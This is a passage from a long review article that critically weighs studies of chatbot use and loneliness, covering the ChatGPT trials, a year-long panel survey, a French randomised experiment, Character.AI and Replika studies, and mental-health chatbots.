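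Evidence from real users suggests that loneliness and chatbot use probably influence each other. Lonelier people seem to turn to chatbots more. Some evidence, mainly from a year-long survey and a large French experiment, also suggests that using chatbots for company or personal conversation makes people lonelier. Both studies were of adults in general, so they show little about severely lonely people.

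### What the ChatGPT trial randomised

Fang and colleagues' four-week ChatGPT trial is the best-known source for the claim that heavy use makes people lonelier. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a way of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The 981 people who finished were split across nine groups, with an average of 109 in each.

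The researchers did not randomise how long people talked. Participants had a daily task of about five minutes and could keep talking for as long as they liked. On average they did little more than the task, so "heavy use" in this trial often means only a few extra minutes.

The first version of the paper appeared in March 2025. Its summary linked higher daily use to more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and to less socialising. This version also reported that loneliness fell most among people who talked to the engaging voice. The paper drew wide press coverage, and Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier".

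Fang and colleagues have since revised the paper. They now report no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of their four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They still find that people who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer ended the month with worse results, whichever group they were in.

The randomised part of the trial found no significant effect, and the result that made the news comes from the part where people chose for themselves. Each type of conversation had about 327 people. Even after adjustment for starting loneliness, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.1 SD or more, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. It also had no group without a chatbot.

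The association between time spent with the chatbot and loneliness is also small. Each extra standard deviation of daily use goes with a loneliness score about a quarter of a point higher, on a scale from 8 to 32. The hypothetical breakups above would produce a difference of nearly half a point per standard deviation, even if the chatbot had no effect. Much milder misfortunes among the heavier users could therefore account for the whole association.

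Reverse causation is also possible, despite the adjustment, because the researchers measured time spent with ChatGPT over the same four weeks in which loneliness could change. Someone who became lonelier in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more in the third and fourth, and would then have finished the study lonelier and with a higher average daily use.

The direction of cause is even harder to establish for emotional dependence. People who feel they need a chatbot will spend more time with it, so dependence and time spent would be linked even if extra use never made anyone more dependent.

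### Would change scores have settled it?

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) made similar criticisms of the first version in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*. They argue that distressed people probably sought out the chatbot more, and that a few minutes a day is unlikely to have done much harm. Both points are reasonable and still apply to the revised paper.

Ophir and colleagues' statistical objection is less convincing. They argue that Fang and colleagues should have analysed the change in each person's loneliness from start to finish, instead of predicting the final score while adjusting for the starting score. In their hypothetical example, Jonny starts at 32, the highest possible score, uses the chatbot a lot and improves to 22. He is still lonelier than most participants at the end, so they think the analysis would wrongly link his heavy use to loneliness.

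It would not, because the adjustment accounts for Jonny's starting loneliness. In the first version of the paper, the coefficient for starting loneliness was 0.877. The average participant started at about 18 and Jonny started 14 points higher, so his predicted final score would be about 12 points above average, or roughly 30. He finished at 22, which is 8 points better than predicted and would count in favour of heavy use.

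If heavy users started out lonelier, using change scores instead would have made the chatbot look more helpful than it was, because regression to the mean alone would make those users improve more than light users. Neither method accounts for events during the study, such as a breakup in the second week, that could affect both loneliness and chatbot use.

Ophir and colleagues recommend experiments that randomly assign how much people use a chatbot. They also warn that their criticisms don't show that chatbots are safe, since four weeks may be too short for lasting dependence or withdrawal from other people to develop.

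### What ordinary ChatGPT use can add

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a second paper alongside the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), which covers everyday use of ChatGPT. Software searched conversations for emotional content, such as signs of loneliness or dependence, so that researchers did not have to read them. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that the team also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and surveyed 4,076 users, and it puts the total number of conversations at about 3 million. Fortune gives nearly 40 million "interactions", presumably individual exchanges.

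Phang and colleagues found that very heavy users showed more signs of dependence, and that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Averages across ChatGPT users in general are therefore a poor guide to the few who rely on it for comfort.

The platform study is much weaker evidence about causes because its participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. They were surveyed at only one point in time, so the survey can't distinguish people who became dependent through heavy use from people who were already desperate for company when they found ChatGPT. Millions of conversations make the description more precise, but they don't solve that problem.

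### Does confiding in a chatbot become a habit?

People might come to use chatbots more because they are lonely, but also for other reasons, such as trying one and finding it better than expected. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined this second possibility in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, using three short studies with 1,951 participants and a longer one with 981.

In the short studies, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another person. On average, they expected people to be more supportive than AI (by 0.43 SD) but more judgmental (by 0.71 SD). They thought AI was slightly more confidential and expected equally good advice from both. Expectations about support and judgment were the strongest predictors of their choice.

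In two of the studies, participants then had a five-minute text conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI or a human listener, regardless of which they had chosen, and told them which one they were talking to. Both kinds of listener had instructions to be supportive and empathetic. One study used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6. Across the two studies, 529 people talked to an AI and 415 to a person.

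People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had first wanted a person. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences affect later choices.

Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companionship, whose members had mostly begun emotional conversations unintentionally while using general-purpose assistants for something else. This suggests that heavy use need not begin with loneliness, which matters for judging whether lonelier people use chatbots more. A person could ask ChatGPT for help with a difficult email to her sister, end up talking about the sister, and return the following week with another family problem.

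The 28-day study tested whether preferences shift over a longer period. It almost certainly used the same participants as Fang and colleagues' trial. The two studies have the same number of people, length and three types of conversation, both were collaborations with OpenAI, and Fang and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab worked on both papers, so the papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

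Over the month, participants who had personal conversations with the chatbot became more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI rather than people, but those who had practical conversations did not. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, so the evidence that the chatbot caused this shift is stronger than the evidence that heavier use increased loneliness.

This finding concerns only preferences. In the same trial, people assigned to personal conversations did not end up significantly lonelier or socialising significantly less. They may have come to prefer a chatbot for some problems while seeing their friends as often as before. A month may also be too short for changed preferences to affect a friendship. Shi and colleagues conclude that these choices progressively redirect people away from human connection, which is a stronger claim than the trial's results on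 socialising support.

### How a cross-lagged model works

Researchers can learn more about whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first by surveying the same people several times. Folk and Dunn (2026), who had also worked on the UBC trial, did this for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*

They used the logic of a cross-lagged panel model. "Panel" means that the same people answer each time, and "cross-lagged" means that each variable predicts the other one at a later date. The basic model has two equations:

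later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use + everything else

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness + everything else

The researchers first use each person's current loneliness to predict their loneliness in the next survey. If the coefficient a is 0.6, someone who is 1 SD lonelier than average in January should be about 0.6 SD lonelier than average in May.

The researchers then check whether chatbot use improves that prediction. If people who used chatbots 1 SD more in January are typically 0.1 SD lonelier in May than their January loneliness would suggest, b is 0.1. The same test in the other direction gives d, which is positive if people who were lonelier in January use chatbots more in May than their earlier use would suggest.

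If only d is positive, lonely people turn to chatbots, but there is no sign that chatbots make them lonelier. If only b is positive, heavier use comes before greater loneliness. If both are positive, loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

Even then, loneliness and chatbot use would not necessarily drive each other up in a runaway spiral. Suppose that b and d are both 0.1 over four months. A 1 SD rise in loneliness would lead to a 0.1 SD rise in use by the next survey, which would add only 0.01 SD of loneliness by the one after, so the feedback would fade almost at once. A serious spiral would need much larger coefficients, at least in some people.

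A well-known weakness of the basic model is that it mixes differences between people with changes within them. A shy man who lives alone may be lonelier than his neighbour and use a chatbot more in every survey, even if changes in his chatbot use don't affect his loneliness, or the reverse. Many researchers therefore estimate each person's usual level, called a random intercept, and look at departures from it. They can then ask whether the man is lonelier than usual after a period in which he used the chatbot more than usual.

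This controls for stable causes such as shyness, childhood experiences or a long-standing disability, but not for causes that change during the study, such as a breakup.

### A year of surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn studied 2,149 adults over 12 months, half of them in the UK and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), their average age was 40 and they were split nearly evenly between men and women. Of the four surveys given during the year, 979 people completed all four, 466 completed three, and 704 completed one or two.

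In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the previous four months. These purposes included regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. In any one survey, 26% to 30% reported doing so, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. The study is therefore mostly about people who did not use chatbots socially, and the social users probably ranged from people who had asked a chatbot once about a job offer to people with a chatbot partner.

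Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and with a broader measure of social connection, which they describe as more stable.

| Measure | Did loneliness or low connection predict more use? | Did use predict more loneliness or lower connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Single question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

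The link from loneliness to chatbot use is better supported than the link from use to loneliness, because it appears on both measures and the other appears on only one.

Dunn defends the result on the single question. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says that one wouldn't expect chatbot use to change a person's whole self-image within months, and that any changes should be fairly subtle. On this view, feelings of isolation change more easily, so an effect should appear there first, while the broader measure is too stable to show one within four months.

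Another possible explanation is that answers to a single question are noisy. Suppose everyone's loneliness stays the same all year and chatbots have no effect on it, but lonelier people use them more, with a correlation of 0.3. If half of the variation in answers to the single question is noise, the basic cross-lagged model will still produce a coefficient of 0.11 for chatbot use. With a longer scale on which only a tenth of the variation is noise, the coefficient drops to 0.03.

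This happens because one noisy answer doesn't fully capture how lonely someone is. Heavy chatbot use is another sign of loneliness, so it helps predict the next answer even though it has no effect on loneliness. Looking only at changes within people would remove the error in this example, where nobody's loneliness changes. When loneliness does change from month to month, noise can still create some of the same error.

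Dunn and Folk found a link on the single question but none on the broader measure, which both Dunn's explanation and the noise explanation predict. Asking several questions about recent isolation would help to tell the explanations apart. If Dunn is right, the link should persist or grow stronger, but if it came from noise, it should shrink.

The survey also asked about moving home, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent, so Folk and Dunn could check some obvious confounders. According to Hedrih, people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. That makes breakups an unlikely explanation for the results, at least over four months. But someone who turned to a chatbot in the week after a breakup and stopped a month later might not show up in this analysis. The list also leaves out job loss, illness and bereavement,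 any of which could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

The four-month gap between surveys is another limit. It works best for effects that take about four months to appear, and nobody knows whether these do. If a chatbot makes someone lonelier within days, most of the change happens between two surveys, and the analysis can't show whether the chatbot use or the loneliness came first. If the harm takes three years to develop, a one-year study is too short.

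Hedrih does not report how large the coefficients were, so it is hard to judge how much the link from use to loneliness matters in practice. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they had not committed in advance to testing a specific prediction in a specific way. They tested two measures of loneliness in two directions, so a single significant result is more likely to be a fluke than in a study with one planned test. Dunn adds that the effect of chatbots on severely lonely people is still unknown.

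### Does it matter what people use ChatGPT for?

The longitudinal link in Folk and Dunn's survey concerns social use in general. A Japanese study, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), followed 3,533 adults for six months and looked separately at conversation, asking questions, seeking advice, writing, programming, organising data and translation.

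The researchers used a latent change model, which estimates both where people start and how much they change. They could then test whether people who used ChatGPT more for a given purpose were worse off at one point in time, and separately whether changes in use went with changes in wellbeing. They also tested whether loneliness could be a mediator, meaning that using ChatGPT makes people lonelier, which in turn makes them feel worse.

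In *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, people who used ChatGPT more for social purposes, particularly asking questions and seeking advice, were lonelier at a single point in time, and their loneliness was in turn associated with lower wellbeing. The paper found no such chain of associations over six months and interprets this as a sign that the effects may be short-term.

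Reverse causation is at least as good an explanation. People without much company may ask ChatGPT the questions that others would ask a friend or spouse. Lonely people would then ask more questions at any given time, as in the first table above, but asking more questions over six months would not necessarily make anyone lonelier. If this explanation is right, chatbot use never had a short-term effect on loneliness.

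Still, the result doesn't rule out an effect. If most people's habits hardly changed over the six months, the researchers had few changes in use to compare with changes in loneliness. The researchers would also have missed an effect that was complete before the study began.

Results for practical uses were mixed. People who organised data with ChatGPT had higher wellbeing at one point in time, while programming with it was associated with falling wellbeing over the six months. Neither link depended on how lonely people were. It is hard to see why help with code would harm wellbeing. People who program under pressure at work may both use ChatGPT more and become more miserable, or the link may be due to chance, since so many uses were tested. A similar link between loneliness and companionship calls for the same caution about cause, even though it is easier to believe.

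The Japanese and four-country results do not directly contradict each other. Folk and Dunn studied social use of any chatbot and found that it predicted loneliness on a single question but not on a broader measure. The Japanese study covered only ChatGPT. Together, the studies give consistent evidence that lonely people use chatbots more for social purposes, but inconsistent evidence that this use makes them lonelier later.

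### An experiment with personal conversations

Random assignment controls for differences in shyness, breakups and stress at work together. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik randomly assigned half of a sample of French adults to a group asked to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with a generative AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. The sample included 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

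This design fills two of the gaps in the ChatGPT trial by randomising whether people had regular personal conversations and including a group who were not asked to have them. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, lists planned dates in January and February 2026 and a representative sample of the French population. Winter may well have affected people's mood, but it would have affected both groups.

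The request led the first group to use AI for social and emotional purposes substantially more than the control group. They enjoyed the conversations, but by the end of the month they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

This is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier, and the changes in meals and visits suggest that these conversations replace time with other people. But lost time may not be the only cause. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or keep people going over the same worries, leaving them less inclined to go out or call somebody. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of lost time.

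Personal conversations with a chatbot can also encourage contact with other people. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half rehearsed it with an AI, and half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who rehearsed were more likely to have the real conversation. So a chatbot may lead people towards others when the task is about contacting them, even if talking to it about oneself every day may lead them away.

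The French control group had no daily task, so some of the rise in loneliness could have come from examining one's life every day for a month. Doing this in a diary might have had the same effect. In the UBC trial, students who chatted with a bot and students who wrote in a journal ended up about equally lonely. A third French group that kept a journal instead of using an AI would have shown whether the AI mattered.

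Osmonbekov doesn't report the size of the effects, and they may be very small. By a standard calculation, an experiment with 12,365 people in two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. For the same chance of detection, Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial needed a difference nine times as large. The smaller trials that found no change in loneliness could have missed a very small effect, so they don't conflict with the French result. But the French result does make it harder to believe that daily personal conversation with AI makes the average adult noticeably less lonely.

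But the average French adult has not sought out a chatbot for company, and the researchers asked people to have conversations that many would not otherwise have had. Shi and colleagues found that people preferred an AI's support to a human's only when they had chosen the AI, so people who choose to use chatbots might fare better than people who are asked to. They might also fare worse if they talk for hours instead of having one conversation a day.

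Random assignment is harder with people who already rely on a chatbot, because researchers cannot control who wanted to confide in one in the first place. They can, however, randomly assign current users to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did with regular users of AI assistants. For very lonely people, the closest evidence is still Lu and Guo's five-month Replika study, in which a structured programme had the opposite result.

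## What happens to people who keep using a companion app for a year?

People who use a companion app heavily tend to still be heavy users a year later. By then they are slightly less happy than lighter users who started out equally happy, and they spend less time with other people. It is unclear whether the app causes this. The evidence comes mainly from a survey of Character.AI users and a study of what Replika users wrote on Reddit. Both followed adults who had chosen to use a companion app and were not selected for being lonely or ill.

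### The Character.AI survey

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Their average age at the start was 30, and 59% were in a romantic relationship. On average, they rated their loneliness near the middle of the scale. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, surveyed 1,131 users only once, so it could not show what came first.

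The researchers measured engagement in three ways, including interaction intensity and self-disclosure. Interaction intensity combines answers to seven questions, such as how long people chat each day, how many characters they can discuss private matters with, and whether they feel out of touch without them. Self-disclosure is how easy people find it to be open and personal with a character, not what they confided.

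Companionship use is how much people treat the characters as company. In the first survey, participants chose companionship, productivity, entertainment or curiosity as their main reason for chatting. In the second, they rated each reason separately, so the two sets of answers are hard to compare. The researchers therefore also had a language model classify users' brief descriptions of their relationship with the characters, using the same method for both surveys.

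### Heavy users tended to stay heavy users

People whose intensity was 1 SD above average at the start were typically 0.43 SD above average a year later. They also tended to score 0.32 SD higher for companionship use and 0.28 SD higher for self-disclosure. Each extra SD of intensity roughly doubled the odds of still using the app.

Companionship use also persisted. People who had named companionship as their main reason for use scored about half a standard deviation higher on companionship use a year later than people who had named another reason. Self-disclosure persisted more weakly, at 0.14, and did not predict later intensity or companionship use.

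Zhang and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of engagement reinforce one another. There is fairly good evidence that intense use leads people to see a chatbot as company, since the link appears both in users' ratings and in their own descriptions. However, the link in the descriptions was weaker and no longer significant when the researchers excluded people who had quit. The evidence that companionship leads to more intense use depends on how the researchers measured companionship. People who chose it as their main reason for using the app later used the app more intensely, by 0.40 SD. When the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions, the effect was 0.03 SD and not significant.

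These coefficients describe where people stood relative to one another, so they would be just as high if everyone had halved their use. The average answer on daily time was lower in the second survey, corresponding to roughly half an hour a day. Lighter users were more likely to return for it, so the drop does not prove that people cut down, but there is no sign of general escalation.

Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the characters as company rose from 173 to 217. The share who described a character as a romantic or intimate partner hardly changed, going from 3.3% to 3.6%.

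### How much lower was their wellbeing?

Zhang and colleagues proposed that early engagement leads to continued engagement, which in turn lowers wellbeing. To estimate the size of this pathway, they multiplied its two links:

indirect association = (early use → later use) × (later use → later wellbeing)

For intensity, this is 0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03. The calculation adjusts for initial wellbeing, age, gender, relationship status and how long people had already used the app. The figures for persistence differ slightly from those above because each model here includes only one kind of engagement.

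| Kind of engagement | Early use → later use | Later use → later wellbeing | Indirect association | Direct association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Companionship, from users' descriptions | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Companionship, from users' ratings | 0.23 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
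| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.04 (not significant) |

These associations are very small. Judging by the spread of individual answers, 1 SD of the wellbeing score is about 1.4 points on its seven-point scale, so −0.03 SD is about 0.04 of a point. The average would fall by that much if one user in four lowered one of their six answers by one point. How happy people were at the start predicted their later wellbeing much better, with a coefficient of 0.75.

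The statistical evidence is also weak. The indirect association for self-disclosure is barely significant (p = 0.048), and the one for companionship depends on which measure the researchers use.

In the last column, early use did not *directly* predict later wellbeing, which means its only significant link with wellbeing was through later use. But the direct and indirect links together give a total association of about −0.06 SD for intensity, or a little under a tenth of a point, and Zhang and colleagues describe the total associations as significant.

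### Did the use come before the unhappiness?

The researchers measured later use and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the link between them doesn't show which came first, although the paper's title says that sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing. In the proposed pathway, only the link from early use to later use spans the year, and it shows just that people's habits of use tend to last.

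Low wellbeing could therefore be causing heavy use, rather than resulting from it. A woman who became depressed in the tenth month might start talking to a character most nights, and would then report heavy use and low wellbeing in the twelfth.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by simulating how much people might have used the app between the surveys. They blended each person's two scores in different proportions, added random noise, and checked whether the simulated use was still associated with lower wellbeing at the end. It was, but the association weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. This would be expected if unhappy people were chatting more at the time of the second survey, or if recent use does more harm than use a year ago. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations because blending two existing scores adds no information about the months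 between them.

The total association of −0.06 SD is better evidence because it relates use at the start to wellbeing a year later. Depression in the tenth month cannot have caused heavy use in the first month. But some heavy users' wellbeing may already have been declining when the study began, for instance because of a worsening illness. Folk and Dunn's year of surveys has the same weakness.

### Do chatbots take time away from other people?

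A chatbot could make someone lonelier by displacing time with friends and family, which does people more good than time on a screen. Researchers made the same argument about the internet in the 1990s and later about social media.

Time spent on a companion app may not replace time with other people. Half an hour a day is three and a half hours a week, which could take the place of an evening with a friend or, just as easily, of television. Someone who chats at one in the morning is probably losing sleep rather than time with other people.

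In the second survey, Zhang and colleagues asked people how long they spent each day with others in person, including at work or in class. More intense users reported spending less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect association between intensity of use and wellbeing of about −0.02. The results were almost identical for companionship use and self-disclosure.

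In-person time accounts for roughly 30% of the association between each kind of engagement and wellbeing, and for 12% to 19% among people who were still using chatbots. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's summary that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the links. After the researchers accounted for in-person time, the association between intensity and wellbeing shrank from −0.08 to −0.06. It was no longer statistically significant, but most of it remained.

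A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey. To show displacement, they would need evidence that people saw less of others after using the app more. A man who has worked alone from home for ten years would report little contact and perhaps heavy use, even if the app hadn't reduced his contact with others. This part of the analysis also doesn't adjust for how happy people were at the start, so long-standing depression could both keep people at home and lead them to chat more.

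The month-long French experiment is better evidence that chatbot use displaces time with other people, because Fréget, Reshef and Senik assigned participants at random. Those asked to talk with an AI every day saw less of their friends and family.

Displacement may also depend more on effort than on hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a companion that is always available and attentive could make human relationships seem tiring by comparison. Someone might then stop calling friends even with plenty of free time. Those friends would lose company too, even if they never use a chatbot themselves. The survey tested neither idea.

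### The missing 63%

Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. The odds of returning fell by about 37% for each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start, and by about 27% for each additional standard deviation of wellbeing. Single people were more likely to return: they made up 41% of the original sample but 52% of those who answered again.

Adjusting for people's starting use and wellbeing accounts reasonably well for these known differences, but not for changes after the first survey. If many contented heavy users found full-time jobs and stopped doing paid online surveys, the heavy users still in the study would make heavy use look worse than it is.

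Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to adjust for dropout. They estimated each person's chance of returning from data collected at the start, then converted it into an inverse Mills ratio, which is larger for people who seemed unlikely to return. They included this ratio in the equations predicting later chatbot use, in-person time and wellbeing. It should account for part of any unmeasured difference between people who tend to drop out and people who tend to stay.

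The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection to the outcome. The main candidate here is the number of tasks a person had already completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. But people who complete thousands of online tasks may well spend more time at home. Consistent with this, people who resembled the dropouts reported more time with others in person (0.18), so the study may have lost many of its more sociable users. There was no such sign for wellbeing, where the figure was about 0.01.

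The researchers gave the 108 people who had stopped a score of zero for all three kinds of engagement. That score would be wrong for anyone who had moved to another chatbot, such as Replika or ChatGPT. The paper is inconsistent on this point, describing the group in one place as having left Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots.

Zero also means different things on different scales. Self-disclosure runs from 1 to 7, so a zero places someone who quit below the lowest score a user could get. The intensity score is an average of standardised answers, so zero normally means average use. The paper does not specify whether the researchers assigned the zeros before or after standardising.

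The main result does not depend on this choice. When Zhang and colleagues left out the people who had quit, the indirect associations for intensity and self-disclosure grew to −0.06. But an analysis of only those who stayed excludes people who left because the app was making them miserable or because they felt so much better that they no longer wanted it.

### Did Character.AI users become lonelier?

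Average agreement with "I feel lonely" rose from 3.81 to 4.06 on a scale where 7 means strongly agree, a difference of 0.13 SD. In the researchers' scoring this appears as a drop from 4.19 to 3.94, because they reversed the answers so that a higher number means less lonely.

Even this is not evidence that people became lonelier. As with life satisfaction, the second average leaves out many of the happier participants. The survey also had no comparison group of people who did not use companion apps.

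### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Yuan and colleagues compared Replika users with three other groups of forum users. They identified the Replika users from forum posts between January 2023 and February 2025, and 1,984 remained after matching. The comparison groups were 5,849 people from forums about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 5,657 from forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and 6,770 from general forums about films and cute animals.

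The researchers matched people on how often they posted, their 500 most common words, the emotional tone of their language, and how often they had already written in ways that suggested depression, anxiety, stress, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. This strict matching made the groups reasonably similar, but it also removed over 1,400 of the 3,451 Replika users they had identified. The hardest users to match are those least like other Reddit users, and they may include some of the loneliest or most devoted.

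To measure distress, Yuan and colleagues used programs trained to recognise posts resembling those in forums about loneliness, depression and suicide. They calculated the share of each person's posts that the programs flagged in the year before and the year after. The table shows the extra change among Replika users compared with each group. The figures appear to be percentage points, so 0.58 would mean about six more flagged posts per thousand.

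| Language | Compared with AI chatbot forums | Compared with voice assistant forums | Compared with general forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
| Focus on relationships (share of words) | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

Replika users' posts contained 63% to 106% more language about loneliness than those of the matched groups, and 28% to 52% more language about suicidal thoughts. These relative increases are large, but both kinds of language remained uncommon.

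The comparison assumes that the groups would have changed in parallel without Replika. Yuan and colleagues checked graphs of the year before and saw no systematic divergence, which gives the assumption some support. But the graphs cannot rule out a crisis at the time someone joined a Replika forum, and the researchers acknowledge that their study cannot establish causality.

Replika users' activity on Reddit shows no clear sign of withdrawal. Their posting fell relative to users of the AI chatbot and general forums, but rose relative to users of the voice assistant forums. The range of topics they wrote about narrowed slightly relative to the AI chatbot and voice assistant groups, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as reaching out less to other people, but it widened relative to the general forums.

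### What can language reveal about health?

Public posts have advantages as evidence because people wrote them without a researcher asking, and thousands of posts can show a change that two questionnaires would not.

But the programs identify kinds of wording, not illnesses. In tests, they were about 90% accurate at telling posts from a depression forum apart from other posts. Nobody checked them against a clinical assessment of these users. They rely on single words and short phrases, so they could easily count praise as a sign of harm, for example when someone writes that she was desperately lonely until she met her Replika.

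The way the study dates the start of use makes this problem worse. The "after" period begins with a person's first post in a Replika forum, and the paper does not describe excluding posts in those forums from the analysis. In one post that the paper paraphrases, someone who had been losing friends and lived on a fixed income wondered whether Replika could help with the loneliness. If that was the person's first post there, the analysis would count it as loneliness *after* Replika, even though it describes the reason for trying the app.

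In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Yuan describes users' posts as increasingly revolving around their relationships. That need not mean that they had more or better contact with people. Posts in the Replika forums could also explain much of the increase, because a man describing what "she" said last night uses similar words whether he means his sister or his chatbot.

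Some of the distress may also come from changes to the product. Replika abruptly removed its erotic roleplay feature in early 2023, near the start of the study period, and many users were upset. Their posts from those weeks would reflect the loss of part of a companion rather than the effect of having one.

Another possibility is that people who got used to discussing feelings with a chatbot began to write about them more freely elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the increase in grief-related language may mean users were expressing and working through difficult emotions, yet they treat the rise in language of loneliness and suicidal thoughts as a sign of harm. Either reading could be right in each case, and word counts alone cannot show which is. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes the finding more carefully, as an increase in "adverse psychosocial expression".

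The rise in distressed language would be much harder to explain away if it persisted in a simple reanalysis that excluded every post from the Replika forums and every mention of chatbots elsewhere. For now, the study is a reason to worry about some long-term Replika users, particularly because suicidal language increased relative to all three comparison groups, but it is weak evidence that Replika made them ill.

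### Eighteen users in their own words

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 American adults who were using Replika, Character.AI or similar apps. They recruited participants in 2025 from online groups about AI companions, choosing people of varied ages and backgrounds. The participants were moderately lonely on average, scoring about 2.2 out of 3 on a short questionnaire.

Many users started out of curiosity or during a period of loneliness. Over time, some gave the chatbot a personality that met a particular need. One man whose girlfriend had died chose a celebrity character who shared her positive outlook, and told it everything. Others came to see the chatbot as an irreplaceable confidant. The researchers describe a progression from trying the app to deeper involvement and then bonding, based on a well-known model of how human relationships develop. They interviewed each person only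 once, so the order of these stages comes from what people remembered.

Several interviewees said chatbots had helped them with human relationships. One man's conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, so he rehearsed them with a character who resembled her and found that this helped him organise his thoughts. Others described growing apart from people. One said his family and friends complained about how much he used chatbots. Another met disapproval whenever she tried to introduce people to chatbots, which could make a user less willing to talk about an important part of her life.

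A user could benefit from the app and also withdraw from other people. One woman under 25, who was married or had a partner, said Replika had taught her to stop rushing into decisions. She also said she no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put human contact first, but usually ended up alone in bed, chatting with Replika.

Her account fits the idea that chatbots displace human contact partly because they take less effort. She had people she could see and wanted to see more of them, but the chatbot was easier. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that AI companions subtly make human relationships seem more demanding, and that over time people stop reaching out.

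The interviews show that this can happen, but not how often. Everyone interviewed was still using a companion app, so the study would have left out anyone who had practiced a few conversations with one, made friends and deleted it.

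## Do mental-health chatbots keep helping people with lasting depression or anxiety?

People with depression usually improve more in their first weeks of using a mental-health chatbot than similar people who don't use one. The advantage looks smaller a few months later, though only a handful of trials have followed anyone for that long. Anxiety improves less than depression, and there is little evidence that loneliness improves along with either. Researchers mostly chose participants by how they had been feeling recently, so the results are weak evidence about people who have been depressed for years.

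### How a mental-health chatbot works

Most of these chatbots use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep them depressed or anxious. A typical exercise separates an event from what someone believes about it and from the consequences of that belief. Suppose a man's friend doesn't answer a message, and he decides that she is tired of him and stays at home all weekend. The chatbot would ask him to write down each part, then ask what evidence he has for the belief and how else he might explain her silence. In other exercises, people plan worthwhile activities, gradually face something they fear, or practise relaxation. Many chatbots also ask users to rate their mood regularly, and some direct them to a crisis line if they mention suicide.

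Older mental-health chatbots used scripts. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* (Dosovitsky, Pineda and colleagues, 2020) describes one called Tess, which had 12 modules on depression, covering subjects such as distorted thinking, diet and self-compassion. Each module consisted of 13 to 56 prewritten messages. Software chose a module based on what the user had written, and switched to another if the user raised something more urgent.

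In the first randomised trial of a mental-health chatbot, college students used Woebot for two weeks. Their depression fell by about 0.44 SD more than that of students who only received information, but their anxiety did not fall any more than the other group's, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

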